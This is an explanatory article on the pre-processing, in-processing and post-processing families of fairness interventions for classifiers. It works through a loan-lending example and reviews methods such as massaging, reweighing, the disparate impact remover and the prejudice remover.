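# Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing: three families of fairness interventions and the limits of the grouping

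## The three families, their origin and the terms needed

A fairness intervention is a deliberate change to a decision system meant to make it fairer. These systems learn from records of past cases to estimate something about a person, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and an organisation uses the estimate to grant or refuse a benefit. If the records reflect prejudice or unequal circumstances, the system tends to perpetuate them, often without anyone at the organisation intending it.

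Computer scientists usually sort fairness interventions by where they act. Pre-processing changes the data a system learns from, in-processing changes the learning procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of an existing model. Some methods fit more than one family, and some interventions fit none. The labels are still standard, and anyone who applies a method or checks how someone else applied one will encounter them early.

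### From records to a decision

Suppose a bank wants to automate part of its lending. Each of its records on past borrowers has three parts. The features X include income, existing debts and years in the current job. The protected attribute A is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. The label Y is the outcome the bank wants to predict, with Y = 1 (a positive label) for a borrower who repaid and Y = 0 for one who did not.

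The choice of label matters because a label can record either a past decision or a later outcome. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gives loan approval as an example of Y, which makes the label a past decision. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) analyses one dataset of past credit decisions and another that records whether borrowers repaid. A model that predicts past approvals perfectly will reproduce the loan officers' judgement, including any prejudice. Repayment is a better target, though a bank observes it only for the people it lent to. Predicting repayment also leaves room for what economists call statistical discrimination, in which a lender judges an individual by the average record of the group.

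A learner is the training algorithm that turns data into a model. It searches for the model with the smallest loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions depart from the recorded labels. Every record normally counts equally in the loss, but a record can be given a sample weight, a number that sets how much it counts. A record with weight 2 has the same effect as two identical records with weight 1.

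For each new applicant, the finished model computes a score, its estimate of the probability that the applicant's true label is positive. The bank lends to everyone whose score is above a threshold. *Conscientious Classification*, a 2017 guide for working data scientists by d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, uses the same sequence of features, score, threshold and action. Each family of interventions has a place in this sequence.

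| Stage | In the loan example | Family that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The bank assembles X, A and Y for past borrowers | Pre-processing |
| Training | The learner fits a model to the records | In-processing |
| Score | The model estimates an applicant's chance of repaying | Post-processing |
| Threshold and decision | The bank lends if the score is above the threshold | Post-processing |

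A bank uses pre-processing if it gives some records a larger sample weight before training, in-processing if it adds a penalty for group differences to the loss, and post-processing if it sets a different threshold for one group without changing the data or the learning algorithm.

A simpler idea is to delete A and change nothing else. The resulting classifier is group-blind, meaning that it does not use the protected attribute when it decides; a group-aware classifier does. Deletion prevents little beyond the explicit use of A, because other features can stand in for it. Ruggieri and colleagues found an example in their repayment data among clients who lived in regions with the highest crime and unemployment and whose loans ran for 31 to 42 months. Of these clients, 94% had repaid without problems, compared with 75% of those in regions with only one or two cities. A bank could be tempted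 to stop lending to that subgroup. However, every client in it was over 56, and it contained 80% of the older clients in the wider group, so a rule based on region would in effect have excluded clients by age.

The dataset has only 827 loans, so such a narrow slice of it includes few people. The percentages illustrate how a proxy works but don't measure how common proxies are. Calmon and colleagues add that removing the protected attribute may even conceal indirect discrimination. A bank that has deleted A also can no longer compare its decisions across groups.

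### The loan example in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 from group a and 400 from group b, and the model produces only four different scores. Suppose also that the scores are accurate within each group, so 60% of the applicants with a score of 0.6 would repay, whichever group they come from.

| Score | Group a: applicants | Group a: would repay | Group b: applicants | Group b: would repay |
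|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 260 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 150 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 600 | 360 | 400 | 120 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose recorded label is positive. Here it is 360 out of 600, or 60%, in group a and 120 out of 400, or 30%, in group b.

The bank starts with a threshold of 0.5 for everybody. It lends to the 450 members of group a with scores of 0.6 or 0.8, and to 50 members of group b. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is therefore 75% in group a and 12.5% in group b. The threshold magnifies the difference between the groups. People in group a are twice as likely to repay as people in group b but six times as likely to get a loan, because most of group b has a score of 0.2, which is below the threshold.

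The decisions agree with the labels in 704 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 70.4%. The bank cannot improve on this with the same scores. In both groups, most people with scores of 0.6 or 0.8 repay and most with scores of 0.2 or 0.4 do not, so any departure from the 0.5 threshold adds more errors than it removes. Choosing another threshold for fairness will therefore reduce accuracy as measured against these labels.

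### Three criteria of fairness

Whether 75% against 12.5% is unfair depends on the fairness criterion. Three criteria are common, and all compare rates between groups. In the notation used here, Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision and the vertical bar means "among people with".

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Parity does not depend on the labels. In the example the two rates are 75% and 12.5%, a clear violation. In practice people seldom insist on exact equality. Calmon and colleagues measure the gap as |p/q − 1|, where p and q are the two rates and 0 means parity. With group a as the reference, the bank's gap is |0.125/0.75 − 1|, or about 0.83. They mention the "80% rule" of US employment guidelines as a legal standard that can be translated into a limit on this gap. Under that rule, a selection rate below four fifths of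 the highest group's rate is a warning sign, which corresponds to a gap of more than 0.2.

Equal opportunity looks only at people whose label is positive. It requires equal true positive rates, meaning that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

The bank lends to 310 of the 360 people in group a who would repay, a true positive rate of 86.1%. In group b it lends to 32 of the 120 who would repay, a rate of 26.7%, and turns down the other 88.

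Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds equal false positive rates, so that people who would not repay also have the same chance of a loan in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The bank fails here too. It lends to 140 of the 240 people in group a who would default (58.3%) and to 18 of the 280 in group b (6.4%). Group a therefore benefits from both kinds of mistake, because the bank rarely rejects its members who would repay and often lends to those who would default.

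| At a threshold of 0.5 | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 75% | 12.5% |
| True positive rate | 86.1% | 26.7% |
| False positive rate | 58.3% | 6.4% |

Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate. The selection rate equals the true positive rate times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times one minus the base rate. When base rates differ between groups, both criteria can hold only if the true and false positive rates are equal, in which case the decision carries no information about repayment. A perfect model, which would lend to exactly the 480 people who repay, would satisfy equalized odds but select 60% of group a and 30% of group b.

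*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that treats demographic parity (also called statistical parity) and equalized odds as the field's early standards, gives a reason to be cautious about all such figures. Practitioners tend to compute one number per criterion and compare it with a fixed limit, but that number is noisy in small groups, so the check raises false alarms. If the loan figures came from a random sample, the true positive rate of group b would be based on 120 people, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A gap of 59 points is far outside that margin, but a bank that reported a gap of five points as a finding, or its disappearance as a success, might only be reporting chance variation.

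### Where the grouping comes from

The division into three families is older than most of the methods it is now used to sort. It goes back at least to *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a journal article accepted in August 2009 and published in May 2010. The paper is about finding discriminatory decisions in historical records, which it calls discovery. Its discussion of related work includes only one paragraph on prevention, which means building a classifier that does not repeat such decisions. In that paragraph, Ruggieri and colleagues write that they "foresee" three strategies, which they call pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

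"Foresee" was the right word, because the grouping outlined where research might go and they cited only two existing methods. For pre-processing, they proposed borrowing from privacy research, which already had techniques for altering a dataset so that nobody could infer certain facts from it, and they cited a method by Kamiran and Calders that distorted the training data in a controlled way. They cited no method for in-processing. For post-processing, they cited their own work. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) had studied classifiers made of if-then rules. Each rule has a confidence, the share of matching records for which its conclusion holds, and the paper corrected the confidence of discriminatory rules after the learner had produced them.

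Three years later there was more to report, and the count had gone up to four. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, reviewed work from law, economics, statistics and computer science, and listed four "non-mutually exclusive strategies" for prevention:

- Distorting the training set in a controlled way, for example by changing labels, reweighting records or resampling them. The survey counts it as an advantage that this works with any learner.
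- Modifying the learning algorithm. One method trains a separate model for each group; another changes how a decision tree chooses its questions; a third adds a term to the objective that the learner minimises.
- Altering the model after training, as with the corrected rule confidences.
- Leaving the model as it is and correcting its predictions when it is in use. The survey's example, from Kamiran and colleagues, changes decisions close to the boundary between yes and no, where no feature clearly supports either answer and discrimination has the most room.

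Unlike the 2010 list, the survey separates altering a trained model from correcting its predictions. A decision tree illustrates the difference. The tree uses a series of questions to sort each applicant into a leaf, and each leaf has a decision attached. Kamiran and colleagues, in another method that the survey covers, relabel some of the leaves. The bank then stores a different tree, and every later applicant who lands in a relabelled leaf gets the new decision with no further step. Such a tree can run without data on anyone's group. If the bank corrects predictions instead, the stored tree stays the same and a second rule adjusts its output. If that rule is meant to keep decisions in proportion between groups, it needs the applicant's group at the moment of decision. An auditor who examines only the model file would find the relabelled leaves but miss the second rule.

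Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo's tutorial *Algorithmic Bias* (2016), given at KDD, a large data-mining conference, dropped the distinction and returned to three approaches, describing post-processing as modifying "the results of data mining models". D'Alessandro and colleagues (2017) credit the tutorial for the names and show where each group of methods fits into a data scientist's workflow. Calmon and colleagues (2017) write that one can modify the training data, the learning algorithm or "the ensuing decisions themselves".

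In 2010 post-processing meant changing the model, but by 2017, at least in the wording of Calmon and colleagues, it meant changing the decisions. Read strictly, their list does not cover a relabelled tree, which is not training data, a learning algorithm or a decision. Their example of post-processing is a 2016 method by Hardt and colleagues that works on the outputs of a finished model. The prominence of that method may have helped to narrow the term, though this is a guess. Most people today would probably still classify the relabelled tree as post-processing, because the change comes after training.

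Later papers, by contrast, kept the caveat about overlap. Calmon and colleagues write of modifying "one or more" of the three, and d'Alessandro and colleagues of using one or a combination. No paper in this line presents the families as strictly separate. When a system's documentation uses the word "post-processing", a reviewer should still ask whether somebody changed the model or only what happens to its outputs.

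## Changing the training data (pre-processing)

Pre-processing changes the training records and relies on that change to affect the decisions of an ordinary learning algorithm trained on them. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on reducing unfairness in classifiers, of which 123 used pre-processing.

To apply these methods to the loan example, we can treat the 1,000 applicants as past borrowers and assume the bank knows whether each one repaid. Each of the four scores then stands for a profile, a combination of features such as income and debts. Before changing the data, the bank should set aside some records with their original labels, which it will use to check the finished model.

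### Deleting the protected attribute

The smallest change is to remove the protected attribute, A, from the records. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) trained a decision tree on four datasets, with and without A, and compared the groups' selection rates each time.

| Dataset | Gap with A (percentage points) | Gap without A |
|---|---|---|
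| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Census income | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| Communities and crimes | 40.1 | 38.1 |
| Dutch census 2001 | 34.9 | 17.9 |

Deletion halved the gap in the Dutch census and barely moved it in the other three. The effect depends heavily on which features remain. Calmon, Wei and colleagues used the same census income source in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, the conference version of their 2017 paper, and found that dropping sex reduced discrimination considerably. They measured the gap as a ratio instead of a difference, but their result more likely differs because they kept only age and education, whereas Kamiran and Calders kept nearly every feature, including one with the values "husband" and "wife". A bank could delete such proxies too, but when Kamiran and Calders removed the features most correlated with sex one after another, accuracy fell along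 with the gap.

A bank can measure how much its remaining features reveal about the protected attribute. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, propose training a second classifier to predict that attribute from the other features. They judge it by its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups, on which random guessing scores 50%. In the loan example, someone who guesses group a for the two upper profiles and group b for the two lower ones misclassifies 25% of group a and 12.5% of group b. The balanced error rate is 18.75%, so the profile reveals a lot about the group.

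Feldman and colleagues also derive a limit, 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. If the best possible classifier for predicting group membership from the features has a balanced error rate above this limit, no decision rule that uses only those features can violate the 80% rule. When β is 12.5%, the limit is about 48.4%, and the error rate on the loan data is far below it, so the data fail the test. The test is reliable only with a strong classifier, because a weak one can have a high error rate even when the features reveal group membership.

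### Massaging

If the labels differ between groups, the bank can change some of them. Kamiran and Calders call their method for this massaging, and it has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the original records and use it to rank people by their estimated chance of a positive label.
2. List the members of the disadvantaged group with negative labels, highest score first, and the members of the other group with positive labels, lowest score first.
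3. Take the first M people from each list and flip their labels.
4. Train the final model on the modified records.

The ranking picks the people whose labels fit their profiles least well, or who at least lie close to the boundary between yes and no, so that the flips disturb accuracy as little as possible. M is the smallest number that closes the gap without changing the total number of positive labels:

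M = (base rate of a − base rate of b) × n_a × n_b / n

Here n_a and n_b are the group sizes and n is their sum. For the bank, M = 0.30 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 72. Each pair of flips lowers the rate in group a by 1/600 and raises it in group b by 1/400, so 72 pairs bring both rates to 48%.

In group b, the 72 new positives are the 2 defaulters with the 0.8 profile, the 16 with the 0.6 profile and the 54 with the 0.4 profile. In group a, the bank relabels 72 repayers as defaulters: the 10 with the 0.2 profile, the 40 with the 0.4 profile and 22 of the 150 with the 0.6 profile. Group a now has 288 positives out of 600 and group b has 192 out of 400.

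### Reweighing, resampling and synthetic records

Kamiran and Calders themselves describe massaging as "rather intrusive". Reweighing reaches the same 48% without touching a label. Each record receives a sample weight that depends only on its group and its label:

W = P(A) × P(Y) / P(A, Y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent. The denominator is the share that actually has it. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1. For members of group a who repaid, the weight is 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8.

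| Group and label | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, repaid | 360 | 0.8 | 288 |
| a, defaulted | 240 | 1.3 | 312 |
| b, repaid | 120 | 1.6 | 192 |
| b, defaulted | 280 | 0.743 | 208 |

A mistake about a repaying member of group b now adds twice as much to the training loss as the same mistake about a member of group a. Because the weights act through the loss, reweighing has close equivalents in the other two families, which a later section works out.

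If a learning algorithm cannot use weights, the bank can build a new training set whose four cells match the weighted counts of 288, 312, 192 and 208 records. Uniform sampling draws these records at random from each cell, with repetition. Preferential sampling removes or duplicates borderline cases. It removes the lowest-ranked repayers of group a and the highest-ranked defaulters of group b, and it duplicates the lowest-ranked repayers of group b and the highest-ranked defaulters of group a.

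Other methods add artificial records. SMOTE, a technique for datasets in which one class is rare, creates examples close to existing ones, so the training data does not repeat the same person. Hort and colleagues also describe a method by Sharma and colleagues that copies the dataset, swaps the protected attribute in the copy and adds the copied records step by step. If the bank added the whole copy, every profile would appear equally often in both groups with the same labels, and both base rates would be 48%. A would then not help predict the label, so the learner would not use it. Deleting A has the same effect, and in the loan example no decision would change.

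Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on census income data, in which the share of men with a high income is 19.45 percentage points higher than that of women. They balanced the training records, left the test records unchanged and measured the gap in the predictions. With preferential sampling, the gap of a decision tree fell from 16.5 to 3.3 points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. The gap of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each record according to the seven most similar ones, fell from 17.9 points to 0.1. Reweighing and uniform sampling generally gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and reducing the gap than massaging and preferential sampling.

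The effect of massaging also depends on the learner. When Kamiran and Calders raised the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19 on massaged data, accuracy and the remaining gap both tended to rise. A learner that averages over many records is less sensitive to a few altered ones. They therefore suggest a noise-sensitive learner when a small gap matters most and a stable one when accuracy matters most.

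All these methods try to remove the difference in base rates, and so they aim at demographic parity. That makes sense if the labels record prejudiced decisions, but it is harder to justify if the difference has an acceptable explanation. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that turns away more men because more men have had several accidents. Their formulas would remove that difference too, and they leave it to future work to allow for such explanations.

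### The disparate impact remover

Feldman and colleagues leave the labels alone and change the features. Their method, now known as the disparate impact remover, moves each group's values for a feature to a common distribution while keeping everyone's rank within the group. For income, the bank would proceed as follows:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group, for instance the 80th percentile of group b.
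2. For each rank, take the income at that rank in every group and compute the median. With two groups this is the midpoint. The medians form the common distribution.
3. Replace each person's income by the value that the common distribution has at their rank.

In symbols, x′ = F_M⁻¹(F_g(x)), where F_g gives the rank of x within group g and F_M⁻¹ gives the value at that rank in the common distribution. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented test scores that have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100 for women, and a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50 for men. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both scores become 625.

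Full repair can discard a lot of information, so the method allows partial repair. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards the common distribution:

x′ = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

The loss of usefulness from repair varies widely. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the label. Full repair by sex lowered it from about 74% to 72% in the census income data. In the German credit data, where the protected attribute was age, full repair lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

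The remover works only on features whose values can be ordered. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories in their experiments, and a bank would have to do the same with region, the proxy for age in the earlier lending example. The method also repairs features one at a time, so income and debt can each have the same distribution in both groups while the two together still predict the group. To check for this, the bank can repair the held-out records as well and try to predict A from all the features together.

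A model trained on repaired incomes also needs repaired incomes for new applicants, and the bank can compute those only if it knows each applicant's group. Part of the method therefore runs every time the bank makes a decision, even though the method counts as pre-processing.

### Optimized pre-processing

The methods so far follow a fixed recipe, and the bank finds out afterwards what it cost. Calmon and colleagues turn the question around. The user states how much discrimination and how much change to individual records is tolerable, and an optimisation program looks for the least damaging transformation within those limits. The result is a table of probabilities that gives, for each kind of record (x, y) in each group, the chance of turning it into each other kind (x′, y′). The features must therefore be discrete, such as income bands. The transformation has to meet three requirements:

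- Discrimination: the rates of each transformed label must be similar across groups, |P(Y′ = y | A = a) / P(Y′ = y | A = b) − 1| ≤ ε. In an alternative version, each group's rate must be close to a chosen target.
- Distortion: the user assigns a penalty δ to every possible change, and for each kind of record the expected penalty must not exceed a budget, E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | A, X = x, Y = y] ≤ c.
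- Utility: among the transformations that satisfy both limits, the program picks the one that keeps the joint distribution of features and labels closest to the original.

The distortion limit is essential to the method. Without it, the program could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. Both groups would then have the same label rates and the overall distribution would be intact, but no record would have anything to do with the person it was meant to describe. A limit on average distortion would still permit drastic changes to the records of rare kinds of people, so Calmon and colleagues apply the limit to each kind of record separately.

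The demonstration uses the COMPAS data, records of US criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica, with reoffending as the label. The penalty is 1 for moving someone to the neighbouring age band and 2 for deleting a recorded reoffence. It is 10,000 for adding a false reoffence or moving someone by more than one age band, which almost rules out those changes. With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the recorded reoffending rate fell from 59.3% to 40.4% for Black men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men. The rates for Black and white women stayed at 39.3% and 36.7%.

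The limits can also be impossible to satisfy together. With a tighter limit of c = 0.25, the program found no solution once ε was lowered to about 0.2. This result is useful because it exposes the conflict, whereas a fixed procedure would have produced a dataset anyway.

New applicants' data is also transformed. Their labels are unknown, so the bank uses a version of the transformation that averages over the possible labels and changes only the features. The bank must know each applicant's group to do this. Because the changes are random, the model can receive different features for two identical applicants from the same group. On held-out records, Calmon and colleagues brought the gap close to their targets of 0.05 and 0.1 with two standard learners, with some loss of accuracy.

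### Balanced data and unequal decisions

A model trained on balanced data can still make very unbalanced decisions, contrary to the expectation behind pre-processing. In the loan example, suppose the bank trains a group-blind model on the reweighed records, in which both groups have a base rate of exactly 48%. The model uses only the profile, so its estimate for each profile averages over the two groups. The weighted share of repayers is 43% in the 0.4 profile and 53% in the 0.6 profile. With the threshold still at 0.5, the bank lends to the same people as before, 75% of group a and 12.5% of group b.

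Massaging also changes no decisions here, since the share of positives in the massaged records is 47% in the 0.4 profile and 58% in the 0.6 profile. A group-aware model trained on the massaged records would lend to 75% of group a and 35% of group b, which is an improvement but far from parity. Training it with the weights instead would bring it much closer. The example is crude because it has only four profiles. With hundreds, some would cross the threshold, and the outcome would probably lie between no effect and parity, as it did in the census experiments.

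Calmon and colleagues state that, for balance in the data to carry over to a group-blind model, the label must no longer depend on the group among people with the same transformed features. The reweighed loan records do not meet this condition, because within each profile the weighted repayment rate is higher in group b than in group a. A bank can add the condition to the optimisation, but the problem then becomes much harder, and the program may return a solution that is not the best one. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee depends on the model fitting the transformed data well.

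To test for this failure, the bank runs the finished model on the held-out records, applies the threshold it intends to use and compares the groups' selection rates. If it cares about equal opportunity or equalized odds, it also compares true and false positive rates, since balancing the base rates guarantees neither criterion. Checking the training data for balance can't replace these comparisons, because reweighing produces that balance by construction.

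### The FairPrep benchmark

Published comparisons sometimes mix the two kinds of evidence. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents FairPrep, a benchmark for pre-processing methods that builds on the open-source toolkit AIF360. It covers five datasets and four methods: reweighing, the disparate impact remover, optimized pre-processing, and learned fair representations, which re-encodes the features and belongs in a later section. The first stage measures the data before and after pre-processing. The second trains a model on each version of the data, typically with 70% of the records for training and 15% each for validation and testing, and tries every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99.

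Oldfield and colleagues report three datasets for the first stage. The ratio in the table is the disadvantaged group's base rate divided by the other group's, so 1 means the two rates are equal.

| Dataset and measure | Original | Reweighing | Learned fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Optimized pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income: base rate | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.239 | 0.252 |
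| Census income: ratio | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.601 | 0.360 | 0.816 |
| COMPAS: base rate | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.031 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| COMPAS: ratio | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.906 |
| German credit: base rate | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.694 |
| German credit: ratio | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.927 |

Learned fair representations changed the overall base rate drastically. In the German credit data, they relabelled every applicant as a good risk, which made the groups' base rates equal but left a model nothing to distinguish. In the COMPAS data, the number of positive labels dropped from 2,795 to 161. The difference between the groups' base rates shrank from 13.5 percentage points to 0.8 only because hardly any positive labels were left, and the ratio between the rates did not change. A report of a smaller gap should therefore include the overall base rate. On held-out records,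 the same fault appears as an overall selection rate far from the original one and a balanced accuracy near 50%.

Oldfield and colleagues conclude from these figures that the disparate impact remover has little effect on its own. The figures cannot support that conclusion because they describe labels, and the remover changes only features. Its columns would match the original even if it changed the predictions. Only the second stage could show how much effect the remover has, and the paper shows second-stage results for just one method on one dataset. With logistic regression on the census income data, reweighing brought most fairness measures closer to zero across the range of thresholds, with about the same balanced accuracy. The gaps between the groups' error rates still fluctuated somewhat.

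### Defending the changed records

A bank that massages its data may have to explain to a regulator why its training records list 72 defaulters as having repaid. If the labels were past approvals, the bank could argue that it had corrected decisions that were probably prejudiced, but repayment labels record what happened, so changing them makes the records false. Optimized pre-processing raises the same problem on a larger scale. In the COMPAS example, it deleted nearly a third of the recorded reoffences of Black men. According to the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), relabelling and altering features are not always legally permissible, and reweighing makes the process less transparent, though it leaves the records intact.

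Massaging is also hard to defend at the level of individuals. It flips as few labels as possible and stops when the totals match, so one of two similar people may get a new label while the other keeps the old one. In the loan example, 22 of the 150 repayers with the 0.6 profile in group a lose their positive label, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 128. Luong and colleagues instead relabel people until similar cases have consistent labels. Kamiran and Calders think this is probably preferable legally, but they are unsure whether it yields a fair classifier.

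Altered labels distort the scores too. All 90 members of group b with the 0.4 profile are labelled as repayers in the massaged data, so a group-aware model would give them a score of 1.0, although only 36 of them repaid. A bank that also used the score to set interest rates or reserves would badly misjudge its risk. It can detect this by comparing scores with actual repayment on the held-out records, separately for each group. It should also train a second model on the unaltered data and examine the cases where the two models disagree, because it will have to justify those decisions.

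Such checks assume that the held-out labels are reliable. If the labels record past approvals, they contain the same prejudice as the training data, and a model that has less of that prejudice will look less accurate than it is. Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may then be the desired result.

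## Changing the learning procedure (in-processing)

In-processing makes the difference between groups part of what the learner optimises, whereas an ordinary learner does not account for how its errors fall on different groups. It is the most common approach in research, used in 212 of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues surveyed. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as powerful but often computationally demanding and tied to a particular type of model. A bank that buys finished scores from a vendor can't use these methods.

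### Penalties and constraints

Fairness can enter training in two general forms, which Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, set out in a survey of in-processing. One adds a penalty to the loss:

minimise L(θ) + λ × D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss, D measures the disparity between groups, and λ sets how much a unit of disparity costs. The other form sets a limit, ε, on the disparity:

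minimise L(θ) subject to D(θ) ≤ ε

Suppose the bank rates each lending rule by its accuracy minus a penalty of λ = 0.15 times the gap in selection rates. The table compares four rules, each with one threshold per group.

| Scores accepted in group a | Scores accepted in group b | Selection rates (a, b) | Accuracy | Accuracy − 0.15 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and above | 0.6 and above | 75%, 12.5% | 70.4% | 0.610 |
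| 0.6 and above | 0.4 and above | 75%, 35% | 68.6% | 0.626 |
| 0.8 only | 0.6 and above | 33.3%, 12.5% | 65.4% | 0.623 |
| 0.8 only | 0.4 and above | 33.3%, 35% | 63.6% | 0.634 |

The original rule, with a threshold of 0.5 for everybody, ranks last. The rule in the bottom row ranks first, and no other pair of thresholds does better. It nearly closes the gap, mostly by cutting loans to group a from 450 to 200, while loans to group b rise from 50 to 140. Of the 250 people in group a who lose their loan, 150 would have repaid. The penalty depends only on the size of the gap, so closing the gap by turning away people in one group lowers the penalty as much as closing it by helping the other group.

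Increasing the penalty strength λ changes which rule is best only at certain values. The original rule is best below λ = 0.08, the rule in the second row is best between 0.08 and about 0.13, and the rule in the bottom row is best above that. The bank can't know these values in advance, so it has to train models with several values of λ and measure the gap each time. A limit on the gap is easier to set because it is stated in the same units as the gap.

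The two forms can also give different results. With a limit of 0.25 on the gap, the best choice is the third row, which no value of λ selects. The forms are interchangeable when the loss and the disparity measure are both convex, but selection rates are not convex. Convex roughly means that a function has a single valley and small downhill steps lead to its lowest point.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) compares penalties with constraints, using census income data and data on law students. In the law data, a stronger penalty did not always reduce unfairness, while unfairness in the constrained models closely followed the limit set. Training with constraints took slightly more computation but removed the need to search for a good λ.

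Either form can produce a useless model if it is applied too strongly. In the loan example, once λ exceeds about 7, the best rule is to lend to nobody, which has a gap of zero and an accuracy of 52%. Something similar may have happened when Khatti and colleagues imposed two fairness constraints on the census model at once. The resulting model was right for 69% of men and 89% of women, about what it would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. They present the result as a success because the model met both constraints. A selection rate close to 0% or 100% is a sign of this failure, which can be found by checking the overall rate, as with the relabelled datasets in FairPrep.

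### The prejudice remover

Most learning algorithms improve a model in small steps guided by the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A selection rate provides no useful gradient because it stays the same while the scores shift a little, then jumps when somebody crosses the threshold. In-processing methods therefore replace the gap between groups' selection rates with a smoother quantity, and they differ largely in which quantity they use.

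Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012), chose mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They call the result the prejudice index:

PI = Σ P(Ŷ, A) × ln [ P(Ŷ, A) / (P(Ŷ) × P(A)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of decision and group. The index is 0 when the decision reveals nothing about the group, which is demographic parity. It is 0.205 for the bank's original decisions and 0.00015 for the bottom row of the table. Holistic AI's *Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, a documentation page for a software library, also gives a normalised version that divides the index by √(H(Ŷ) × H(A)), where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The original decisions score 0.30 on that scale.

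The prejudice remover is a logistic regression with this index as its penalty, though the same penalty works with other models that estimate probabilities. During training, the index is computed from the model's scores instead of its decisions, because scores change smoothly. As a result, it tracks the actual gap in decisions less closely. The bank's average score is 0.6 in group a and 0.3 in group b, and an index computed from those averages is only 0.044. Applying the threshold then widens the difference between the groups, which the penalty does not account for.

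AIF360 includes the prejudice remover and sets its penalty strength to 1.0 by default. This setting does not determine how large a gap in selection rates will remain, so a report that a bank "applied the prejudice remover" is of little use unless it also gives the penalty strength and the measured selection rates.

### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, started from the 80% rule and explained why a learner can't easily use it directly. The ratio of selection rates is not a convex function of the parameters and, like the rates themselves, it does not respond to small changes. They replaced it with the covariance between the protected attribute and each person's signed distance from the boundary:

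−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (A_i − Ā) × d(x_i) ≤ c

N is the number of people, A_i is 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b, and Ā is the average of A. The distance d(x_i) is positive on the favourable side of the boundary. In logistic regression it corresponds to the log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which is 0 at a score of 0.5. Because the log-odds are linear in the parameters, the constraint is convex and training is about as easy as without it.

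The covariance equals the difference between the groups' average distances, multiplied by both groups' shares of the population. In the loan example, the average log-odds are 0.45 in group a and −0.92 in group b, so the covariance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.37, or about 0.33. A limit of c = 0 would force the two averages to be equal.

Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose everyone in group a has log-odds of 0.5, while in group b 80% have −0.5 and 20% have 4.5. Both averages are 0.5 and the covariance is 0, because a few very high scores raise group b's average, but the bank selects all of group a and only a fifth of group b. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between a smaller covariance and a better ratio of selection rates but did not derive it.

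They did observe it fairly consistently, in census income data on 45,222 people and marketing data on 41,188 bank clients. On test data, their models matched a version of the prejudice remover and did better than preferential sampling, which never reached the 80% ratio.

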